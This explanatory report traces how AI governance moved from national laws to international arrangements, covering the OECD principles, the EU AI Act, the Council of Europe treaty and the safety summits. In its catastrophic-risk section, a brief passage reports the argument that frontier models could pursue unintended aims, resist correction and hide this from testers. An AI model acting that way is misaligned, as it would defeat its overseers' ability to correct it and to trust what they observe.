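# How AI Governance Moved from National Rules to International Agreements

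## How national AI rules become international ones

AI governance is the set of laws, principles and institutions that governments and other bodies use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Most binding rules are national or, in the European Union (EU), regional. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others. China has binding rules on algorithms and chatbots, while the United States has no general federal AI law. Since 2019, governments have added international principles, summits, United Nations (UN) bodies and one treaty. A pathway is the sequence of steps by which a rule or concern in one country becomes an international arrangement.

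### Why a state may want others to regulate too

The most capable general-purpose AI models come mostly from the United States and China, but people use them everywhere, so the harm they cause crosses borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how other states must govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. One of its examples is sexual imagery of children. The developer's choices of training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce such images, and the authorities in the country where the images appear have no part in those choices. They need either action by the developer's home state or a common rule.

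A government that regulates alone may also fear that companies and investment will move to places with lighter rules. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) reports that France, Germany and Italy had misgivings about the AI Act's duties on foundation models (large models on which developers build many products), and that Chinese policymakers relaxed some of their own rules to avoid stifling industry. The risk of losing business shrinks if competing countries adopt the same rule, but the same fear can lead a government to regulate less at home and to resist common rules abroad.

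Market access also gives governments a reason to align their rules. A company that sells in two countries with incompatible rules has to satisfy both, and it will complain to its government about the cost. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to be especially likely to adopt AI rules like the EU's (*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

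Finally, a government gains influence when other countries adopt its terms. It also avoids having to change its own law, and its companies already comply. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then about to lead the European Commission, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel called for an AI equivalent of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that many countries had copied. EU policymakers have since deliberately presented their policies as rules that will spread, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an analysis of the AI Act and global standards.

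### What governments can sign

A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations that creates rights and duties under international law. Its title matters little, since the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* counts agreements, conventions and protocols as treaties if the parties intended to bind themselves. Principles, declarations and codes that states endorse without being legally bound are soft law. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are only stating aspirations. Because soft law needs no ratification, states can agree on it quickly but also ignore it easily.

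Most international AI texts are soft law, and so are many national rules. Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, counting the EU as a single jurisdiction. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law or later protocols. In the standard example, from environmental law, the 1985 Vienna Convention set general aims for protecting the ozone layer, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added specific obligations. There is one such treaty on AI, sponsored by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The treaty is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI is developed or used.

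States usually join a treaty of this kind in two steps. A state first signs, which signals that it intends to ratify and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then consents to be bound by ratifying, once the government has had time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. Even then, the state is not bound until the treaty enters into force, which normally requires a fixed number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's treaty needs five, including at least three from the organisation's own members, according to the European criminal-law journal eucrim. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, so the treaty was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

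A treaty binds states, which must then make companies comply through their own law. An EU regulation such as the AI Act is unusual because it binds companies directly. As *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out, the Act applies to companies in all 27 member states and to foreign companies whose systems produce results used in the EU. The EU is therefore an international arrangement among its members, but to the rest of the world it is much like a single state that can export its domestic law.

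### Who takes part

Some international bodies are clubs, which admit only some states, often based on shared values or technical capability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, and the G7 are both clubs. Universal bodies, mainly the UN and its agencies, are open to every state. Klein and Patrick see uses for both types. A small group of similar countries can move faster and can limit itself to those with relevant expertise, but some aspects of AI require nearly everyone to participate.

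A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue, with none in charge of the others. Climate policy has long worked this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, funds and development banks that answer to different memberships. Klein and Patrick argued in 2024 that AI was heading in the same direction, although OpenAI's founders and others had proposed a single agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. They also warned that a regime complex can leave gaps and duplication between institutions and give dissatisfied states more opportunity to seek a friendlier forum.

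### Five mechanisms

The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularised the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which companies change the products they sell elsewhere, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. The *de facto* effect begins when a large market passes a rule that is stricter than those of other countries, and foreign companies must comply or leave. Hajdari (2026) reported in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's AI code of practice in the hope of keeping access to the European market. A company that complies compares the cost of keeping two versions of its product with the cost of selling the compliant version everywhere. Two versions are expensive if the rule affects an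 early stage of development, because the company must then maintain two technical systems. Once companies have adopted the compliant version worldwide, a similar law in another country adds little to their costs, which makes it easier to pass.

Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether AI companies need only one version of their products. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. Sceptics argue that AI is different because a company can sell the same trained model everywhere, but give full documentation to European customers and only the legal minimum to the rest. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that adapting a model to each market would cost too much. If each side is right about the requirements it describes, EU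 requirements that alter the model will affect products worldwide, while documentation requirements will mostly affect those sold in Europe.

The evidence so far points to a limited effect. Hajdari's figures come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, which found that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. Only 13% of the sample had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act, so the 47% amounts to roughly a hundred companies, some of which presumably sell in Europe and have to obey the Act anyway. The study called the effect "not yet broad-based". *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy documents of chatbot developers and found an explicit reference to the Act only at Mistral, a French company. As for other governments, *Burying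 the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, singled out Peru for two AI laws modeled on the EU's and otherwise found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks.

A state or bloc can also carry its own law into a treaty. It adopts or drafts the law first, then negotiates for treaty definitions, exemptions and duties that match it. If it succeeds, it can ratify the treaty with few changes to its own law, while the other parties have to adjust theirs. When the EU approved the Council of Europe's treaty in April 2026, its governments specified that the EU would implement it "exclusively through" the AI Act and other existing EU law.

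That decision, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), also states that the treaty's scope and substance largely coincide with those of the AI Act. This overlap gave the EU the exclusive power to conclude the treaty, so the EU plans to join alone, in place of its 27 members. When the first parties signed in 2024, von der Leyen said "Europe's AI Act is going global", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention*. The overlap alone does not prove her point, since two texts from the same years and many of the same governments could be similar even if neither was the source of the other.

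Principles can spread from a small group of states with similar views to a larger forum. The small group first agrees on a text, which is easier if the text is not binding. Some of its members then propose the text in a larger forum that has none of its own, and the other members accept it because it is ready and commits them to little. The text then has the backing of states that had no part in drafting it. In 2019, for example, the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, endorsed AI principles drawn from those the OECD had adopted a few weeks earlier.

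The wording can also return to national law. For example, the AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The main objection to this route is that it leaves out most of the world. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) observes that OECD and EU frameworks are gaining influence without the involvement of most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

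National agencies that do similar work can form an international network without a treaty. After one government sets up a technical agency with a new task, others that want its findings or a say in its methods set up their own. The agencies exchange results and develop common methods, sometimes under a memorandum of understanding, which is less formal than a treaty and needs no ratification. Eventually they name the network and hold regular meetings. Several governments founded AI safety institutes around and after the 2023 Bletchley summit, a meeting in Britain on the risks of the most advanced AI. These institutes formed such a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Networks spread methods more easily than obligations. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost every body that evaluates AI lacked the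 power to act on its findings.

Lastly, a dissatisfied state can found a rival body. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes a coalition that dislikes an institution's rules or practices and fails to change them from within. If the coalition has an alternative, it can threaten to leave, and the institution may give way. If other members doubt the threat, or some of them can veto the change, the coalition may carry out its threat. It can take the issue to another existing forum, as rich countries did when they moved intellectual-property negotiations from a UN agency to the world trade talks. Or it can create a new institution closer to its preferences, which Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. The likeliest AI example is the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led body that 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according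 to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that 22 of the signatories were African or Asian and that the others included Russia, Brazil and Cuba. Whether the organisation counts as a rival depends on what it does, because Morse and Keohane's definition requires that a new body's rules or practices conflict with those of an existing one or significantly modify them. The Shanghai agreement declares support for the purposes of the UN Charter.

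### Framing

A framing describes what kind of problem AI is, which implies who should deal with it and how. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) examined texts from the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other forums and found that they all present AI as the start of a new era, as inevitable, and as a source of both opportunity and danger. These descriptions help to justify action, because if AI has no precedent, existing rules appear inadequate and new ones necessary. But they don't specify which ministry should write the new rules, or with whom.

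In a hypothetical case, a company in one country releases a chatbot. A user in a second country asks it how to attack a city's water supply and gets usable advice. The police arrest the user before anyone is hurt.

If governments treat this as a rights problem, they ask whether the people at risk have legal protection, and whether the police may read everyone's conversations with chatbots to prevent the next plot. The justice ministry goes to the talks and looks for partners with similar courts and constitutions. The likely result is a convention on what states owe to individuals. The convention might not cover the state's response to the attack, because governments often exempt national security, as they did in the Council of Europe's treaty.

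If governments treat the case as a safety problem, they focus on the model that gave dangerous help and the tests that should have caught it. Each government sends officials from its technology ministry and engineers from its testing agency to an international meeting. The meeting can be small because few countries host developers of such models, and it will probably include the companies. The participants might sign a declaration and agree on a common test for models before release.

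The government of a poorer country could object that it had no way to test the chatbot and no say in its design. Its foreign or planning ministry would present the case as a development problem in a forum open to every state. The ministry would seek a resolution, or a charter for a new organisation, that promises training, equipment and money.

Trade officials would worry that a dozen countries would then write different chatbot rules and exporters would need approval under each. They would invite the main trading partners and negotiate mutual recognition of test results, or a promise to keep restrictions light. Defence and intelligence officials would ask whether a hostile state could use the same chatbot. They might meet only with allies and agree on export controls, or meet only with the rival state and agree on a hotline or an unpublished understanding.

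Real governments have all of these ministries, and which one takes charge depends partly on their relative strength. A government may also start with a preferred forum and choose the description that leads to it.

### Main steps, 2019 to December 2026

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the dates of the G7 texts, the Global Digital Compact, and the UN's panel and dialogue. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) gives the start date of the AI Act, and the Council of Europe (2026) gives the date of the EU's ratification. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports China's approval.

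| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | The OECD adopts its AI Principles |
| June 2019 | The G20 endorses principles drawn from the OECD's |
| June 2020 | Fifteen founding members launch the Global Partnership on AI |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2021 | UNESCO's member states adopt a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| February 2023 | A summit in The Hague issues a call to action on military AI |
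| October 2023 | China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 30 October 2023 | The G7 issues the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct |
| November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI for sustainable development |
| May 2024 | The United States and China hold government talks on AI in Geneva |
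| May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom co-host the AI summit in Seoul |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 5 September 2024 | The Council of Europe's AI treaty opens for signature |
| 22 September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| November 2024 | The international network of AI safety institutes holds its first meeting |
| February 2025 | The OECD launches a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code |
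| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| July 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| 26 August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| December 2025 | The United States takes over the G20 presidency |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI summit in New Delhi |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies the Council of Europe's AI treaty |
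| 16 July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| 2 August 2026 | Further parts of the EU AI Act begin to apply |
| By 10 November 2026 | China is the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement on the organisation |

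## AI as a human-rights problem: from the OECD Principles to a European treaty

The Council of Europe, the EU's institutions and many human-rights organisations see AI mainly as a danger to rights that people already have. Their case starts with decisions that AI systems make or influence today, such as which applicants an employer interviews, whose benefit claim officials investigate, or whose face a police camera picks out. People disadvantaged by such a decision often cannot find out why it was made. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, says this can make unfair treatment hard to detect, for example in hiring and public benefits.

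In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose claims for closer checks. The country's data-protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether a parent was a Dutch citizen. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Harsh benefit rules and the officials who applied them caused much of the harm, but parents also could not contest their risk scores because they could not see how the model had calculated them.

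A flaw in widely used software affects every case the software processes, far more than a single prejudiced official could handle. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". Elections are another concern. The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion* (2026), in which two committees argued for joining the Council of Europe's AI treaty, warns that generative AI can spread manipulative content on a large scale.

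On this view, governments already owe people liberty, equal treatment, privacy and fair elections, and they owe them the same when a machine takes part in the decision, so AI does not require new values. People lack a practical way to enforce these rights. They need to know that a machine was involved, to have enough information to dispute the result, and to find an authority that will hear the complaint. The Council of Europe calls the rise of AI "a test of democratic security", by which it means security built on rights, institutions and law. Such a project naturally leads to a legal text agreed among states with independent courts.

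### From the OECD to the G7

The OECD's AI Principles of May 2019 were an early and much milder product of this thinking. The 36 countries then in the OECD and six others endorsed them. Under the principles, those who develop or run AI systems should benefit people and the planet, respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and be open enough for people to understand and challenge results. Systems should also be secure, and someone should be accountable for them. Five further recommendations to governments include investing in research, preparing workers and cooperating internationally, so the text was partly about economic growth from the start.

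When the G20 adopted the principles, it kept the sentence on human rights and democratic values, so China, Russia and Saudi Arabia endorsed it too. Endorsing it committed them to little, because each government decides for itself what the words require.

In 2018 Canada and France also proposed a standing international panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The United States stayed out at first because it feared the group would lead to heavier regulation, but it joined in time for the group's launch in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI. Members had to support the OECD's principles, and the OECD housed the secretariat. The partnership's experts produced reports and pilot projects on responsible AI, data, jobs and commercial uses, but no rules. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's own AI work.

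By then chatbots had broadened the discussion beyond human rights. G7 leaders started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, and in October they issued eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should test for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, protect them against theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The code's list of risks includes discrimination and threats to democratic values as well as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

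The Hiroshima code is voluntary. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for it, in which organisations answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risks and the OECD publishes the answers. Outsiders can use the answers to compare companies, but the companies report on themselves, and nobody can penalise one that declines to take part. A rejected job applicant could not enforce the OECD Principles or the code in court.

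### The EU AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed a binding law that sorted AI systems into four levels of risk according to their use. Practices at the highest level are banned. The Commission now lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan, are legal under conditions, which the European Parliament lists as requirements on data, technical documentation, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. Systems at the third level, such as chatbots, must only disclose that they are AI. The great majority of systems fall into the lowest level, where the law adds no duties.

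A model that can write code, give medical advice or sort CVs has no single use, so it did not fit this scheme, and the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU's governments and the Parliament each added provisions on them, and the final deal in December 2023 set separate duties for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them, summarise the content used to train them and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, the developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act was originally designed around the people subjected to AI by others, but these additions gave it a chapter on the safety of powerful models.

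That newer chapter is now the one the Commission is enforcing most visibly. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit then had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and where they had affected the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter objecting that the Act's most demanding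 duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

The duties on high-risk uses, which matter most to the rights view, are further behind. Those for stand-alone systems, such as CV-sorting software, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months and those for AI inside products by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay gave businesses and governments more time to prepare, and many governments needed it. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact point for supervision, according to 高 (2026),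 in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

The omnibus loosened the Act but also added the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The dates below come from the European Commission, the Slovenian regulator AKOS (for the new ban) and the trade body Leaseurope (for high-risk systems).

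| Date | Part of the AI Act that begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; chatbots must identify themselves and deepfakes must carry labels |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software |
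| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products |

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe began work on a treaty in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. One committee studied whether a treaty was feasible, and another began drafting it in 2022. According to the Council of Europe, the participants were its 46 member states, the EU, the five observers (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States), and Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part. China, India and all African countries were absent. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

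The treaty's preamble calls for a "globally applicable" framework, but countries that took no part in the talks can join only after the treaty is in force. They also need an invitation, which every existing party must agree to.

Each party to the treaty must ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, and must try to protect elections, courts and public debate from misuse of AI. It must also apply principles similar to the OECD's, including transparency, accountability, equality and privacy.

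The articles on remedies are more concrete. If a system could significantly affect someone's human rights, the state must ensure that the system and its use are documented. The person affected must be able to get enough of this information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority. States should also try to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. A separate article on risk requires measures to assess and reduce harm to rights, repeatedly, not only at the design stage. It also obliges each state to consider whether to ban some uses, but does not specify any.

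Each party must have at least one independent national body with adequate powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance with the treaty. The only international body is the Conference of the Parties, where governments discuss problems and make recommendations. Each party reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, they negotiate.

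The treaty largely exempts national security. A party "shall not be required to apply" it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law, and national defence is outside the treaty altogether. The treaty applies when a police force uses facial recognition to find shoplifters, but a government may choose not to apply it when an intelligence service uses the same software on suspected foreign agents. The government is also the first to judge whether the exemption covers an activity. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

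### The choice over private companies

The hardest question in the negotiations was how to treat companies. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities, while the EU wanted it to cover companies too. Article 3(1) is a compromise. Under point (a), every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. Under point (b), every party must "address" the risks from all other private activity, either by applying the treaty's principles and duties to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures" that serve the treaty's purpose.

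This choice made it much easier for the United States to sign. Congress would probably have had to pass a general AI law to impose the treaty's duties on companies. "Other appropriate measures" is loose enough to cover existing consumer-protection and civil-rights law, and perhaps companies' voluntary commitments. The Biden administration signed on the opening day. It did not have to state its choice when signing, because a party may wait until it ratifies and may change its declaration later.

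According to the Dutch government's treaty database, only three signatories had made a declaration by October 2026: Norway, Ukraine and the EU. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and duties to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them. The EU's declaration is longer and works differently.

### The EU's declaration of 15 May 2026

The EU deposited its declaration when it ratified the treaty at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău. Formally, the EU takes the same option as Norway, accepting the treaty's principles and duties for private actors, but it will apply them "through the implementation of" the AI Act. The EU adds that its other laws may also contribute, and the European Parliament names the GDPR and EU rules on discrimination, product safety, liability and political advertising.

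The declaration also describes the private activities in the terms of EU market law, as "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. The treaty refers to activities throughout a system's life, which would include its design. A company that develops a system in Europe solely for customers elsewhere seems to fall outside the declaration's wording, although the EU might still have to address the risks under the treaty's general duty.

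Suppose a Spanish company uses software to sort job applications, and the software rejects a woman because of a pattern linked to her age. Spain is not a party to the treaty, but the EU is, and it has promised that private users of AI will respect equality and that people can contest decisions. In practice, the applicant would rely on the AI Act, which classes CV-sorting software as high-risk, and on the GDPR and equality law, rather than on the treaty. The Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so for now she would have only the GDPR and equality law.

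The EU uses a regional law to carry out an international treaty, the clearest such case among AI agreements. It can therefore change how it fulfils the treaty by amending its own law, without asking the other parties. It did this ten weeks after ratifying, when the omnibus took effect. The omnibus postponed several duties, including the fundamental-rights impact assessment, which certain users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and providers of public services, must carry out before they start using them. The European Parliament had singled out this assessment as an important bridge between the Act and the treaty. Uuk notes that the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft template for it in November 2026. None of this breaches the treaty, which is not yet in force. Once it is, the EU will have to meet the treaty's terms whatever the AI Act then contains, but those terms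 are general enough to leave it considerable discretion.

Whether the AI Act also shaped the treaty is less clear. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the Act as "setting a standard globally", and the EU's data-protection supervisor noted in 2022 that the planned treaty was in line with the proposed Act. But work on the treaty began before the Act was proposed. Both texts also took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, the treaty almost word for word. The European Parliament says that the treaty's drafters took account of the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima code and a recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The evidence fits better with the two texts drawing on the same ideas, and the EU being well placed to keep the treaty compatible with its own law, than with others copying the Act.

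### Who has ratified

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories: the EU, still the only one to have ratified, and 20 states. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The last change it logged was Albania's signature in June, and no report of another ratification had appeared by early December. Interest is still growing, but slowly. Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries after one year, so the second year added four.

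The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes the EU as the first party to the treaty, as of May 2026. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed at all. Some web pages contradict this, including Werner's (2024) *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, where a later note wrongly states that these three countries and others had ratified and that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

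The treaty needs four more ratifications, and at least three must come from members of the Council of Europe. This is harder because the EU's 27 member states, which make up more than half of the Council, are not joining the treaty themselves so that the EU can act for them, and the EU is not a Council member. The three must therefore come from the 19 members outside the EU. All of these except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have signed the treaty. Even if the last necessary ratification had arrived on 6 December 2026, the treaty's waiting period would have delayed its entry into force until 1 April 2027.

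EU member states could still join the treaty later. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. The Council of the European Union says that if the other parties refuse, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside the EU. But the parties will not adopt the voting rules until after the treaty enters into force, so member states that join for this reason would be too late to help bring it into force.

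### Is the treaty too weak?

Rights organisations pressed the negotiators to bind companies directly and to drop the security exemption, but they lost on both points. The rest of the treaty is also cautious. States must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may conclude that its existing laws are enough. Many duties apply only "as appropriate", and states must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already require. The treaty bans nothing outright, and no international court or inspector enforces it. The European Parliament supported joining by 455 votes to 101, although its committees said the treaty does not explicitly require human oversight, which means that a person can supervise a high-risk system while it runs.

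Defenders answer that a framework convention is meant to start from a minimum that most governments can accept, and that this one provides for later additions. A stricter text would probably have lost the support of the United States. The European Parliament calls the convention an "international baseline" and notes that each party is free to protect people further. States also keep all their existing human-rights obligations, including when they choose "other appropriate measures" for companies, so they cannot use the treaty as an excuse to protect people less. *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), from the rights organisation CAIDP, emphasises that the treaty covers the whole life of a system and is open to countries outside Europe.

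The reply is more convincing for some states than for others. In Council of Europe member states, people whose rights a government violates can eventually go to the European Court of Human Rights, with or without an AI treaty. The new duties to keep records and inform people would make such a case easier to prove. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay are outside that court's jurisdiction, so the treaty would depend there on domestic courts and the goodwill of governments. A minimum standard also changes little where the law already exceeds it. Of the fifteen Council of Europe members that have signed, seven are candidates to join the EU and would have to adopt the AI Act anyway, while Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway follow most EU market rules through the European Economic Area.

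Switzerland is one of the few signatories where the treaty could clearly lead to new law. It has no AI act and no plan to copy the EU's. In February 2025, its government decided to ratify the treaty and draft the changes to Swiss law that ratification requires. According to the Council of Europe, participants at a conference in Zurich in September 2026 were still discussing how the country would ratify the treaty and change its law.

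## AI as a catastrophic risk: safety summits and safety institutes

The Council of Europe's treaty is meant to protect people from systems that governments and companies already use. Some governments, along with many researchers and AI companies, worry more about catastrophic risk from the next models, the possibility that they could cause very large harm, such as an attack that kills thousands of people. Catastrophic risk includes existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, though many people who take catastrophic risk seriously doubt the existential risk.

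A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They train a model on vast amounts of data and learn what it can do mainly by testing it afterwards, so they cannot promise in advance that it will be safe. Tests may also miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. People who consider AI a catastrophic risk argue that someone could use such a model to design a pathogen or break into a power grid, which would otherwise take a team of specialists. They also argue that the model could pursue aims its developers did not intend and resist correction, and that a more capable model would be better at hiding this from its testers.

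Both kinds of harm would cross borders. A country can ban a dangerous model and still suffer an epidemic that someone abroad used the model to start. If it orders its own companies to slow down, it may lose its lead to a less careful country, just as a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor. On this view, the countries where the developers are based must agree on limits, or at least on how to recognise a dangerous model. This looks feasible because there are so few developers that a few governments could regulate them all.

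The most disputed step in the argument is the claim that people could lose control of AI. In 2023 the evidence for it was mostly theory and small experiments, and leading researchers disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. Supporters replied that a government that waits for conclusive evidence may get it too late to act. That reply is strong for modest precautions, such as testing models before release, but a government would need more evidence to justify stopping development altogether.

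### Who made the case in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

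The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, then made the case in a one-sentence statement, which called for the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as a "global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The companies' support made the warning harder to dismiss, but it also made some people suspicious. Calling a product powerful enough to end the world also advertises it, and an established developer can afford to comply with safety rules that might ruin a smaller one. Other critics, including researchers who study bias in language models, objected that talk of future catastrophe distracted from the people AI was already harming.

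The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the three laboratories in May 2023 and announced in June that the UK would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech in October he repeated the sentence about extinction, but said people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. His ministers told Parliament that they had consulted hundreds of British stakeholders before the summit and encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies. But more than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and individual campaigners complained in an open letter to Sunak that the summit favoured big technology companies and left out the workers and communities most affected by AI.

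### Four summits

The counts below come from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Canadian Prime Minister's copy of the Paris statement (2025), and the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Summit | Text | Endorsed by | US | UK | China |
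|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
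| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

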